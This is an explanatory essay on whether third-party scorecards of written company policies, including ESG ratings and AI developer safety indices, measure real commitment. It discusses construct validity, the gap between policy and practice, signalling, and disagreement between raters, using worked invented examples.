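# Do third-party scorecards of written company policies measure commitment?

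## What a policy scorecard is and what it would mean for one to be valid

A policy scorecard, also called an index, is a published score or ranking of companies based on their written policies. An outside body produces it using a rubric, which is a list of criteria, scoring levels and weights for turning the policies into a number or grade. Campaign groups, rating firms and research institutes publish scorecards on equality at work, corruption, the environment and, more recently, the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Readers often take a high score as a sign that a company is serious about the subject. It is uncertain whether they are right, because a written policy is only indirect evidence of what a company will do.

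The answer matters because people act on the scores. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel (2007), in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?*, write that environmental ratings influence billions of dollars of investment and sway some consumers, activists and potential employees. Delmas, Etzion and Nairn-Birch, in *Triangulating Environmental Performance*, cite a study of *Newsweek*'s ranking of green companies, which found that a place in the top 20% immediately raised a company's stock market value, even though investors could already obtain the underlying data.

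Job seekers also notice published scores and respond to them. *Do Jobseekers Value Diversity Information?* (Choi, Pacelli and colleagues, 2023) reports a field experiment with Zippia, an American careers company that emails job listings to users. Some emails included a score for the diversity of each employer's workforce, some a salary score, and some neither. According to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, 267,494 people took part over eleven weeks in 2021, and those who saw diversity scores clicked on higher-scoring employers than the baseline group did. The scores rated the make-up of the workforce rather than any written policy, and clicking on a listing doesn't mean someone would accept the job.

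Regulation now covers some raters and some company policies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) sets rules for firms that sell environmental, social and governance ratings, after a consultation in which market participants complained of opaque methods. According to the law firm Matheson, the rules apply from 2 July 2026. They exclude non-profit organisations that publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes, and so exempt many of the campaign groups that score policies. The regulation aims at transparency and integrity, but a rater can disclose its whole method and still measure the wrong thing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety framework, the written policy in which the company explains how it will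 identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. They note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

### Where the evidence comes from

Raters get their evidence by reading public documents, sending companies a questionnaire, or asking a panel of experts for a judgement. Many combine these methods.

Reading a company's documents is the easiest method to check, because anyone can repeat the exercise with the same texts. Stelling and her co-authors, at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 weighted criteria on a scale from 0 to 100%. Firm wording ("we will") scored higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). The first edition of their assessment considered every public document, but they dropped that approach partly because companies differ so much in how much they publish. The weakness of scoring documents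 is that the company decides what goes into them.

A questionnaire can collect information that companies don't put on their websites. Sustainable Asset Management, a Swiss investment firm, sent detailed questionnaires to about 2,500 of the world's largest companies, and Delmas and colleagues put the response rate at roughly 20%. The firm's analysts used public information to assess about as many companies that hadn't replied, choosing those that had replied in the past or that seemed especially worth covering, usually because they were large. The resulting sample is unlikely to represent the remaining companies. Companies with something to hide can also decline to answer, and the answers that do come in are self-reported.

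Experts can take account of circumstances that the people who wrote a checklist did not foresee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine AI developers, uses all three methods. Institute staff collected public documents, sent out a survey that five of the nine companies returned, and gave the material to seven experts, who assigned letter grades. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators within each subject area, so each expert decided which mattered most. This makes the grades harder to reproduce, and the institute acknowledges a tension between expert discretion and consistency.

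### Policy, practice, outcome and commitment

Suppose an engineer discovers that a colleague has falsified a safety test. Her company has a whistleblowing policy that names an office where she can report it and forbids retaliation. A written policy like this one is a rule, promise or procedure that a company has put in writing, whether it publishes the text or shows it only to the rater. Practice is what the company's people do. The office may question the colleague and leave the engineer in her job, or it may file the report without acting on it and move her to another team. The outcome is the result the policy is meant to affect, in this case whether somebody repairs the fault before it hurts anyone.

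A company's policy, practice or outcomes can be good while another of the three is bad. A small firm with no written policy may have a director who listens to concerns, and a careful investigation may still miss the fault. Researchers call a lasting gap between policy and practice, or between practice and outcome, decoupling. The Future of Life Institute accounts for this gap with separate indicators for the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy and for how it has treated people who speak up. It found that Meta's policy was reasonable on paper but that the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

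Delmas and colleagues found statistical evidence for keeping these things apart when they combined five environmental measures from three rating firms for 475 large American companies between 2004 and 2007. They used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions along which many measures vary together. Two dimensions accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Delmas and colleagues interpreted one as the processes companies put in place and the other as the environmental damage companies cause. The labels don't fit perfectly, because a measure of resource efficiency that includes emissions and waste fell under processes. In the same data, companies with better marks for environmental reporting tended to cause more damage (a correlation of 0.32). Size probably explains some of this, since bigger companies both report more and pollute more, but an investor who used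 the reporting mark as a sign of low pollution would still have been misled.

Commitment is a company's readiness to carry out its policy when doing so hurts its other interests. Practice also includes the cases where following the policy is easy. For example, an office may deal promptly with complaints about the canteen without ever having faced a report that would delay a product launch or get a senior executive fired.

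Nobody can observe a company's commitment to its policy directly. Commitment is what psychologists call a construct, an attribute such as anxiety or intelligence that an investigator infers from behaviour. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave statements about a construct a general form: people who have the attribute will, in situation X, act in manner Y with some probability. For commitment, X is an occasion when following the policy hurts the company, and Y is following it anyway. Such occasions may come years apart, and a single act can have other motives, so an observer needs to see how the company acts on several occasions.

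Following a policy when it requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence of commitment than an act that requires little. Suppose, for illustration, that a committed company follows its policy on 80% of the occasions when doing so requires a sacrifice, and an uncommitted company on 20%. Seeing a company do so once multiplies the odds that it is committed by four (80 divided by 20), and seeing it on three independent occasions multiplies them by 64. One failure divides the odds by four. Publishing a policy requires little sacrifice, so suppose that 95% of committed companies and 90% of uncommitted ones do it. Seeing a company publish one then multiplies the odds by only about 1.06.

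This is the main theoretical reason for doubting that scores of written policies measure commitment, but it assumes that companies risk little by putting promises in writing, which isn't always true. Stelling and colleagues point out that a precise promise can expose a company to fines or lawsuits. A company that doesn't mean to keep its word therefore has a reason to stay vague. Where courts or regulators enforce such promises, a rubric that rewards precision may partly measure commitment.

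Real costly acts are also harder to interpret than the arithmetic. The Future of Life Institute recounts that the AI developer Anthropic, concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and forfeited the contract. The refusal is evidence that the company would give up a contract to keep a limit, and a policy document cannot supply that kind of evidence. But when reporters later pressed the company's chief executive about the model's possible role in a military strike, he conceded that he did not know how it had been used. The refusal is therefore much weaker evidence that the company could tell when someone had crossed a limit.

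### Two companies and a three-item rubric

A scorecard can be wrong even when every item is marked correctly. In an invented example, a rubric has three items on whistleblowing, each scored from 0 to 100: the text of the policy, how the company handles reports, and how it fixes the problems they uncover.

Alder has a one-page policy that gives a contact and little else, but it investigates every report within a month and repairs nearly everything it finds. Birch has a long, well-drafted policy but leaves reports unread and faults unrepaired. On the three items of written policy, investigation and repair, a rater who knew everything would give Alder 30, 90 and 80, and Birch 90, 30 and 20.

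| What the rater knows, and how it calculates | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Everything; the three items weigh the same | 67 | 47 |
| Everything; half the weight on the policy text | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Everything; 60% of the weight on the policy text | 52 | 64 |
| Published documents only; equal weights; a blank counts as zero | 10 | 47 |
| Published documents only; equal weights; blanks left out of the average | 30 | 47 |
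| As in the fourth row, but Alder answers a questionnaire about handling | 40 | 47 |

The first three rows use the same facts and differ only in their weights. The companies tie when the text counts for half the score and handling and repair split the rest evenly. If the text counts for more and the rest is still split evenly, Birch leads. The right weight depends on what the rater wants the score to represent, not on any fact about whistleblowing.

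The last three rows show disclosure bias, the error that comes from differences in how much companies publish rather than in what they do. Alder publishes its one-page policy and nothing about handling or repair, while Birch prints its poor figures in an annual report. Counting blanks as zero gives Alder failing marks for what it hasn't published. Leaving blanks out of the average rewards companies for hiding poor results. If Birch withdrew its two poor figures, its average would rise from 47 to 90. A rater could also estimate the missing marks. The rating firm Trucost, whose data Delmas and colleagues used, fills gaps in companies' environmental reporting with estimates based on fuel use or a model of their industry. Filling Alder's blanks with an industry average would avoid the zeros but still hide that Alder does far better than average.

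Raters know about this problem. The Future of Life Institute says that because companies control what they disclose, it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. Stelling and colleagues concede that a developer with strong internal practice could score below one with weaker practice and clearer documents. They reply that their criteria cover things developers ought to document publicly, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is reasonable, but it only justifies using the score to judge the document. Alder's low mark would be fair in that sense and still tell us little about what happens to its engineers.

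### Construct validity and its tests

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is said to measure. Cronbach and Meehl held that the question of construct validity arises whenever no single criterion or agreed body of content fully defines the quality being measured. Commitment is such a case, since neither a count of fines nor a list of model clauses would fully define it. They also held that an interpretation of a score has to be judged on all the evidence together with what its proponents assert. A score can therefore be a valid measure of how complete a document is without being a valid measure of commitment.

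Their paper lists content, predictive and construct validity as separate types. Evidence of content or predictive validity still bears on what a policy score means.

A scorecard has content validity if its items are a fair sample of the domain. A whistleblowing rubric with ten items on wording and none on what happens after a report would fail this test. Raters are under strong pressure to leave such gaps because they can score only what they can find out. For instance, the Future of Life Institute leaves out developers' spending on protecting their models from theft, which companies rarely disclose. Content validity can be tested by comparing rubrics with what researchers know about how policies fail.

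Convergent validity is agreement between separate measures of the same thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, described reliability as agreement between maximally similar methods and validity as agreement between maximally different ones. Two people who give the same policy the same score using the same rubric show inter-rater reliability, but they would agree just as well if the company did not follow the policy. Agreement between a policy score and an anonymous survey of employees would be stronger evidence of validity. The evidence on policy scorecards comes from comparisons between rating firms and from employees' accounts of highly scored companies.

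A measure should also correlate only weakly with measures of other things. Campbell and Fiske call this discriminant validation, and their standard example is a test of social intelligence from the 1930s. Three parts of the test correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. Each correlated more strongly, at 0.31 to 0.48, with the part of a general mental test that used the same kind of task, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability. A policy scorecard would have the same problem if its scores correlated as strongly with the size of a company's legal department as with any sign of commitment.

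Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts later conduct or outcomes that it should be related to. Researchers can test it using records of pollution, violations and broken promises, or experiments that compare a company's stated policy with how it treats people. These measures need scrutiny too, since Cronbach and Meehl argue that the criterion used to check a test may be no more valid than the test itself. For example, a company where staff feel safe to speak will probably record more reports of wrongdoing than one where they are afraid, so comparing the raw counts would make the first company look worse.

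Another test is whether the score separates companies known to differ. Cronbach and Meehl describe a scale of attitudes to the church whose makers checked that church members and non-churchgoers scored differently. Churchgoing did not define the attitude, but finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the scale. For a whistleblowing score, the groups could be companies that courts found had punished whistleblowers and similar companies with clean records. The rater would have to mark the policies as they stood before the cases became public, or the score would just reflect the news. Evidence of how companies differ can be found in employees' accounts and documented cases of misconduct.

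Companies can usually read the rubric in advance, unlike most people who take a psychological test. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a test keeps its validity if coaching raises both a pupil's score and his performance at school, but if only the score rises, the test was a poor measure of ability. Birch could hire a consultant to rewrite its policy line by line to match the rubric. Research on how companies react to being scored can show whether they also handle reports better as their policy text improves.

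Cronbach and Meehl ask for an estimate of how much of the variation in a test's scores the construct explains, and reject the simple verdict that the test "is valid". They set bounds on that share by squaring correlations. If commitment is by definition unrelated to how much a company publishes, and a score correlates at 0.40 with that amount, then at least 16% of the score's reliable variation comes from something other than commitment. A correlation of 0.60 with an imperfect but relevant sign of commitment, such as a record of costly acts, would suggest that commitment explains at least 36%. That lower bound is tentative, because the score and the record might overlap for another reason, such as large companies doing well on both.

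## Why written policy and practice come apart

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that an organisation can benefit from having a policy whether or not anyone follows it. This offers an explanation for companies like Birch, which write good policies and leave the reports unread. Much of the later research on decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, starts from their article.

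Earlier theories held that organisations create formal structures to coordinate complicated work. Formal structure means an organisation's departments, positions and programmes, and the goals and policies that connect them. But researchers kept finding that staff broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented, so coordination could not be the only reason for having a formal structure. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations also adopt one to gain legitimacy, which means being accepted as proper by the people they depend on. Laws, professional training and public opinion shape shared beliefs about what a proper organisation has, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. Meyer and Rowan call these beliefs myths because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures work. An organisation that conforms finds it easier to raise loans, donations and investment,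 while one that doesn't may look negligent. One of their examples is the No Smoking sign, which a building needs, whether or not anybody enforces it, to avoid charges of negligence and, at the extreme, closure by the state.

Conforming to outside expectations causes problems inside an organisation. The accepted rules are general and the work is particular, so a curriculum that the government requires may not suit a given class. Different outsiders also make incompatible demands. An organisation could refuse to conform, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that its structure doesn't fit its work, or promise reform, but each of these would lose it support or legitimacy. Instead, it can decouple its structure from its work by keeping the structure that outsiders expect and letting staff work as circumstances require. Managers delegate to professionals, state goals vaguely and avoid collecting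 data on results. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, define their work as treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore information about cure rates.

Outsiders help the gap between written policy and practice persist. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies tend to accept an organisation's credentials at face value, because inspection is disruptive and its results are uncertain. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper but differ a good deal in practice. If they are right, a rater who reads only written policies is comparing companies on what varies least between them.

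The theory also predicts that the gap should be widest where outsiders can't easily judge the results. Customers and governments can inspect a car and reject it, so a carmaker has to keep its procedures close to its actual work. Nobody can inspect a school leaver in the same way, and schools rely more on having the right certificates and courses. Fair treatment of staff and protection against rare accidents are also hard for outsiders to judge, so policies on these subjects should be among the most likely to differ from practice.

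Meyer and Rowan illustrated their argument with examples but did not test it on data. They did not treat decoupling as fraud, and observed that staff who keep up official appearances often also work hard "backstage", coordinating informally to get the job done. A company's practice can therefore be better than its written policies, as Alder's was.

### Policies that go unused and policies that miss their purpose

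Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, tested part of the theory on large American corporations in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They studied stock repurchase plans, which are written, board-approved policies for buying back a company's own shares. Investors welcomed these plans, partly because they return cash that executives might otherwise spend on enlarging the company for their own benefit. A plan gave the number of shares but no date for buying them, and management could buy a few or none. On average, the companies had left 57% of the shares in their earlier plans unbought.

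The shortfall was larger where the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by combining how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, what share of the directors had been appointed after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies also bought back less stock if they shared directors with other companies that had left their plans unused, perhaps because the directors had learned that nobody objected. A buyback plan is closer to an authorisation than a promise, and a company may have good reasons to hold back, such as a rise in the share price. But those reasons don't easily explain why the shortfall was larger under more powerful chief executives.

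Even investors, who had money at stake, sometimes rewarded companies for governance policies the companies did not carry out. In earlier research on long-term incentive plans, which companies adopted ostensibly to tie executives' pay to performance, Westphal and Zajac found that 54% of the plans never led to a grant of shares. They also found that the rise in a company's stock price after it adopted a governance policy could last even if the company did not carry the policy out.

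Some companies fail to carry out a policy without meaning to. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that gaps between policy and practice took different forms and had different causes, even among companies under identical pressure. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. This difference matters when judging commitment, because a company that lacks the money or staff to keep a promise may still be willing to make sacrifices for it.

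Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that researchers have paid too much attention to policies that nobody carries out, such as the unused incentive plans. They call this a policy–practice gap. They think the gap between practice and outcome, or between means and ends, is now more common and does more damage. For instance, a company might follow its policy by training every employee in how to report wrongdoing and answering every report within a day, but the faults would remain if the reports went to an office with no authority to halt production.

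Both gaps appear in a study of charities near San Francisco. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen non-profits and analysed 80 that had a written strategic plan. In 24 of the 80, the plan had no effect on daily work. One leader called the plan helpful "because it's what other people want". The head of an infertility support group said her plan had been a fantasy because the group couldn't afford to hire anyone. In 49 of the 80, planning had become routine, but Bromley and colleagues call this "symbolic implementation" because it was unclear whether planning helped the charities reduce the social problems they existed to address.

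According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that can't tell whether their means serve their ends tend to add internal offices, reform themselves repeatedly and divert resources from their main goals. Outside pressure can make this worse. A regulator might close a gap between policy and practice by prescribing detailed steps that are easy to check, but steps that suit one factory may be useless in another. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges researchers to move on from whether companies carry out their social and environmental programmes to the effects of those programmes.

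A means–ends gap does not count against a company's commitment the way a policy–practice gap does. A company that spends heavily on a useless programme has still shown that it is willing to pay for its policy. A scorecard could therefore measure commitment fairly well and still be a poor guide to pollution, bribery or accidents.

### How courts come to accept written structures as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that American courts in discrimination cases often accepted employers' paperwork instead of checking what happened in practice. Employers had responded to civil rights law by setting up grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. According to Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, in *When organizations rule*, people inside organisations were the first to treat these structures as signs of compliance, and judges later came to do the same. Edelman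 and her co-authors call this process legal endogeneity, because part of the law's meaning comes from the organisations it is supposed to govern.

*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (2015) analyses a representative sample of judicial opinions in federal employment discrimination cases from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It uses logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a result vary with several factors at once. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge inferred that no discrimination had occurred merely because they had structures such as grievance procedures. Some of those employers may have deserved to win, and judges who already favoured the employer may have cited the procedures to justify the ruling. Even so, a judge who relies on a grievance procedure without asking how it works is unlikely to discover that it is ineffective.

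A rater who gives marks for having a grievance procedure makes the same inference as these judges. This inference also affects any attempt to check a scorecard against court records. If two employers discriminate equally often, but judges give one the benefit of the doubt because it has an elaborate procedure, that employer will lose fewer cases and its higher score will seem to have predicted better conduct.

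Regulators may accept policies that companies adopt only for show, for example because they need to be seen to act. In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) question the usual assumption that policymakers who promote a practice expect it to work.

### How writing a policy can create commitment

Edelman's account leaves open whether structures that begin as symbols can ever do good. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of her book *Working Law*, suggests that future research examine the conditions under which they might be effective.

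One way a written policy can change practice is by giving people something to hold the company to. Suppose an engineer reports a falsified safety test and her manager then moves her to another team. If the company has no policy, the manager can call the move a reorganisation. If a written rule forbids retaliation and requires a stated reason for every transfer, she can show the board that the manager broke it. A journalist can report the broken promise, and in some places a court can enforce it. A company that adopted the rule only to look respectable may then have more to lose by breaking it than by obeying it. It would be willing to make some sacrifices to follow its policy, though that willingness might disappear once people stopped watching. Edelman's evidence suggests a limit to this argument, since an employer can also cite the same policy in its own defence.

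Some companies may also come to do what they have said. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* argues this about corporate social responsibility (CSR), companies' voluntary efforts to benefit society or limit the harm they do. The article treats talk as a form of action with its own consequences, so a difference between words and deeds can prompt improvement. Penttilä, in *Aspirational Talk in Strategy Texts*, used a long-running case study to examine how goals that a company cannot yet meet become tied to its strategy documents. Including a goal in these documents at least puts it in front of the people who decide what the company does next.

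Ambitious talk could also have the opposite effect. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (2020), a theoretical article, accepts that such talk can draw employees' attention and scrutiny, but argues that if managers keep repeating it while practice stays the same, tensions build up and employees disengage. It recommends a more "agonistic" rhetoric, one that leaves room for open disagreement.

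The San Francisco charities provide some evidence that organisations can come to use a policy they first adopted for other reasons. Leaders of 71 of the 80 gave opportunistic reasons for planning, such as qualifying for a grant, and 49 of the 80 made planning routine. At least 40 organisations must be in both groups (71 plus 49, minus 80), so at least half of those with an opportunistic motive made planning routine. The evidence comes from the leaders' own accounts, and two researchers who coded a sample of the interviews agreed only 74% of the time about how an organisation had used its plan. Managers are also more likely to come to use a strategic plan than a ban on retaliation, because a plan helps them do what they already want to do and a ban may prevent it.

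If writing a policy creates commitment, a score might be a poor guide to a company's readiness today but a better guide to its readiness in five years. Raters could test this by following the same companies over time. They would need to account for other possible causes of improvement, such as outside inspection pushing companies to keep their promises.

### What adopting a policy signals

Even a policy that changes nothing inside a company can help outsiders judge its commitment if committed companies are more likely to adopt it. Economists call such an action a signal. Outsiders learn less from it when uncommitted companies are also likely to adopt the policy.

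Suppose that 30% of companies are committed, that 95% of these adopt a certain policy, and that 20% of the rest do so too. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an adopter is committed:

P(committed | adopts) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.285 / 0.425 ≈ 67%

Learning that a company has adopted the policy raises the probability that it is committed from 30% to about 67%. If campaigners, investors and customers start to demand the policy, and 90% of uncommitted companies adopt it, the last figure in the formula rises from 0.20 to 0.90 and the 67% falls to about 31%. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 companies.

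| | Little outside pressure | Strong outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Committed companies that adopt | 285 of 300 | 285 of 300 |
| Uncommitted companies that adopt | 140 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| Share of adopters that are committed | 285 of 425 (67%) | 285 of 915 (31%) |
| Share of non-adopters that are committed | 15 of 575 (3%) | 15 of 85 (18%) |

In the example, adopting a policy has become weaker evidence of commitment only because more uncommitted companies now do it, not because any company has become less committed. Something similar seems to have happened on the Corporate Equality Index, an American scorecard of employers' policies towards gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender staff. So many companies earn full marks that the top score hardly distinguishes them.

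As pressure to adopt a policy grows, lacking one stays informative for longer than having one. Under strong pressure, adoption raises the estimated probability that a company is committed by about one percentage point, while the lack of a policy lowers it from 30% to 18%. A scorecard in such an industry may still identify some of the least committed companies after it has stopped identifying the most committed. Small firms are an exception because they may never have needed a written policy.

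Uncommitted companies will adopt a policy whenever the reward is greater than the cost to them. Suppose the reputation a company gains by adopting a policy is worth $10 million. Adoption costs a committed company $4 million, mostly in drafting and administration, because it would have behaved that way anyway. An uncommitted company plans to break the policy and has a 30% chance of being exposed and losing $50 million in fines and business, so its expected cost is $15 million. Only the committed company gains by adopting, so adoption is a reliable sign of commitment. If outside pressure raises the reward to $20 million, both companies gain by adopting, and adoption no longer shows which one is committed. A popular scorecard can raise the reward this much by itself, since it gives companies credit for having the policy.

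A signal of this sort works only if it is harder for an uncommitted company to send than for a committed one. If it is equally hard for both, or takes almost no effort, the policy is what economists call cheap talk. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker has no reason to mislead, as when a driver signals a turn, but a company trying to raise its score has such a reason.

### What makes a policy costly to fake

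For a company that means to break its promises, the expected cost of a policy is roughly the chance of exposure multiplied by the penalty. In the example, an outside audit that raised the chance of exposure from 30% to 60% would double that cost to $30 million. If the audit also cost each company $3 million, faking commitment would cost $33 million, well above the $20 million reward. The committed company would pay about $7 million, or slightly more if the auditors caught an honest mistake. Since only the committed company would gain from having a policy, the policy would again signal commitment.

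A deadline makes a broken promise more likely to be exposed because it sets the date by which the promise must be kept. The executives whom Westphal and Zajac studied had no date for buying the shares, so they could always say that they had not bought them yet. A promise to investigate every report within thirty days leaves less room for this excuse.

Naming an officer responsible for a policy gives employees and reporters someone to question, and gives the officer a reason to avoid blame. The director of one San Francisco charity said its plan failed because nobody measured its targets or kept the process going. But an officer with no independence can help an organization appear committed when it isn't. Westphal and Zajac recount research by Edelman and others at a small college where the affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements while preserving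 discretion over actual hiring and promotion. Naming an officer is stronger evidence of commitment if the officer can take a complaint past the chief executive and is hard to dismiss.

The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditors examine. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to turn inspection into a ceremony, and Bromley and colleagues cite later work on companies that set up special units to deal with their auditors. Auditors who confirm that a whistleblowing procedure exists check the same thing as a rater who reads the policy. They would learn more by tracing what happened to a random sample of past reports, or by interviewing the people who made them.

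Penalties matter only if someone can detect a breach and prove it. A $50 million fine with a 1% chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $500,000, which a large company could treat as a minor expense.

Raters can check a policy's text for all four features, but a company can write down a deadline or an audit as easily as any other promise. A published audit report, a deadline the company met at some expense, or a penalty somebody paid would be stronger evidence. Raters also have to be careful when these features are missing, because where penalties are heavy and auditors make mistakes, a committed company may avoid precise promises on its lawyers' advice. Its policy will then look much like that of a company with something to hide.

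## Do different raters agree about the same company?

Two readers can disagree about whether a policy contains a firm deadline, and two rating firms may look for different things. If raters gave a company unrelated scores, at most one of them could be measuring its commitment well. A scorecard should therefore agree somewhat with other measures of commitment, a property called convergent validity.

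Agreement shows that raters are responding to something in common, but that need not be commitment. Suppose two raters score the same whistleblowing policies, and each rater's scores correlate at 0.9 with how well the policies are drafted. If their errors are unrelated, their scores will correlate with each other at about 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), even if committed companies draft their policies no better than others. Scorecards of AI developers run this risk because they draw on many of the same published documents. Agreement is stronger evidence when the raters' sources are independent.

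Disagreement between raters limits how accurate they can both be. If two scores each had a correlation of 0.9 with commitment, their correlation with each other would have to be at least 0.62, however their errors were related. If it is lower, at most one of the raters can be that accurate.

### How closely ratings match

Much of the evidence comes from environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score companies' performance for investors. These ratings cover practice and outcomes as well as written policy, so they are only indirect evidence about scorecards based on written policy alone. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared how KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI rated the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Some companies in Sustainalytics's top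 10% got a below-average score from another rater.

The average correlation depends on which raters researchers include. An earlier working paper by the same team compared five raters, without MSCI, and found an average correlation of 0.61, according to MIT Sloan. Credit ratings correlate at about 0.99, but credit raters have an easier task because they all estimate the chance that a borrower will default.

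Raters agreed most about the environment (an average of 0.53), less about social matters (0.42) and least about governance (0.30), which limits how well governance ratings as a group could forecast scandals. Berg and his co-authors also compared the raters on narrower topics:

| Topic | Average correlation between raters |
|---|---|
| Membership of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary corporate responsibility scheme | 0.92 |
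| Whether different people chair the board and run the company | 0.59 |
| Environmental policy | 0.55 |
| Energy | 0.38 |
| Water | 0.36 |

Environmental policy is the topic closest to what a policy scorecard covers. Raters agreed about it more than about energy or water, perhaps because they could read the same texts, but they still often differed. They also differed on matters of public record, such as whether the chief executive chairs the board. On lobbying and indigenous rights, some pairs of raters gave scores that were negatively correlated, so companies that one rated higher tended to get lower marks from the other.

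Correlations were higher for the environment as a whole than for energy or water, possibly because errors on separate topics partly cancel out when a rater combines the topic scores. If so, a scorecard's overall score may be more reliable than its scores for single topics.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Berg and colleagues divided the disagreement into scope, measurement and weight. Raters differ in scope when one considers a company's lobbying and another ignores it. They differ in measurement when both assess labour practices but one looks at staff turnover and the other at the number of labour cases in court. They differ in weight when they give the same marks for lobbying and labour practices but disagree about how much each should count. The invented companies Alder and Birch changed places because the rater put more weight on the policy text.

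To separate the three, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and averaged each rater's indicators within a category. They then used regression to estimate how much weight each rater gave each category. These estimates reproduced between 79% and 99% of the variation in the original ratings. For each pair of raters, the researchers counted any difference from categories only one rater covered as a difference in scope. They then compared the shared categories using the same weights for both raters, and counted the differences that remained as differences in measurement. They attributed the rest of the gap between the two ratings to weight.

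On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. If raters used the same weights, their ratings would therefore still differ almost as much. For KLD and MSCI, however, measurement accounted for only 17% and scope for 81%. MSCI owns KLD, and the two ratings probably use very similar data. Raters may differ less in measurement when they share data, but their agreement wouldn't then be independent confirmation.

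The split between scope and measurement depends partly on how broadly researchers define a category. The water category, for instance, includes indicators of recycling, discharges and water shortages. A rater who praises a factory's recycling doesn't contradict one who marks it down for operating in a dry region, but Berg and his co-authors count their difference as measurement. They acknowledge that if they had matched only identical indicators, all of the disagreement would have appeared to be scope. When they used a standard list of 26 broader categories, measurement's share rose to 60%. In an alternative regression-based calculation, scope mattered as much as measurement. Weight remained a minor cause in both checks.

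Some of the measurement differences reflected a "rater effect", in which a rater that gave a company a good mark in one category tended to give it good marks in others. This effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible cause is that analysts specialise in particular companies and let their overall impression influence each mark. Another is that some raters won't give a good mark on any question a company leaves unanswered, so a company that skips many questions would get low marks across categories, whatever its practice. This disclosure bias would affect raters differently depending on whether they use questionnaires.

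### When disagreement is legitimate

Raters who openly measure different things have no reason to agree. An investor who cares mainly about climate change needs a different rating from one who cares mainly about child labour. Berg and his co-authors accept this as a reason for ratings to differ in scope and weight, and think a variety of views may even be desirable. But they don't think it justifies differences in measurement, because ratings should ultimately rest on facts that anyone can check.

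Chatterji, Durand and colleagues compared six raters in *Do ratings of firms converge?* (2016) and found little agreement, even after adjusting for explicit differences in how the raters defined corporate social responsibility. The raters chose different things to measure (a lack of common "theorization") and measured the same things inconsistently (low "commensurability"). Berg and his co-authors point out that the study had only a small subset of the raters' indicators, so it could not establish how much each problem contributed to the disagreement.

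The environmental ratings that Delmas and colleagues studied support the defence more strongly. KLD counted each company's environmental strengths and concerns from media reports, without using information from the company itself. Sustainable Asset Management (SAM) relied mainly on questionnaires and scored companies on their reporting and resource efficiency. Trucost estimated the cost of the environmental damage each company caused.

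Delmas and her co-authors ran a principal component analysis, which gives each measure a "loading", its correlation with an underlying dimension. KLD's strengths and both of SAM's marks had loadings of 0.85 to 0.87 on the dimension they called processes. KLD's concerns and Trucost's damage estimate had loadings of 0.92 and 0.83 on the dimension they called outcomes. The two KLD measures therefore fell on different dimensions, each alongside a measure from another firm.

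The simple correlations show the same pattern. KLD's strengths correlated at 0.66 and 0.58 with SAM's two marks, but at only 0.38 with KLD's own concerns. The concerns correlated at 0.61 with Trucost's damage estimate. This result meets Campbell and Fiske's test, which requires measures of one thing by different methods to agree more closely than measures of different things by the same method. It suggests that the raters were detecting something real about management processes and something else about environmental damage. Delmas and her co-authors warn that combining the two in one index could misrepresent both.

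This still doesn't show that either dimension measures commitment. The processes dimension mixes actions that can be expensive, such as preventing pollution, with publishing a good report, which costs much less. Journalists may also have learned about some of KLD's strengths from the companies' own announcements, which would make the sources less independent than they seem.

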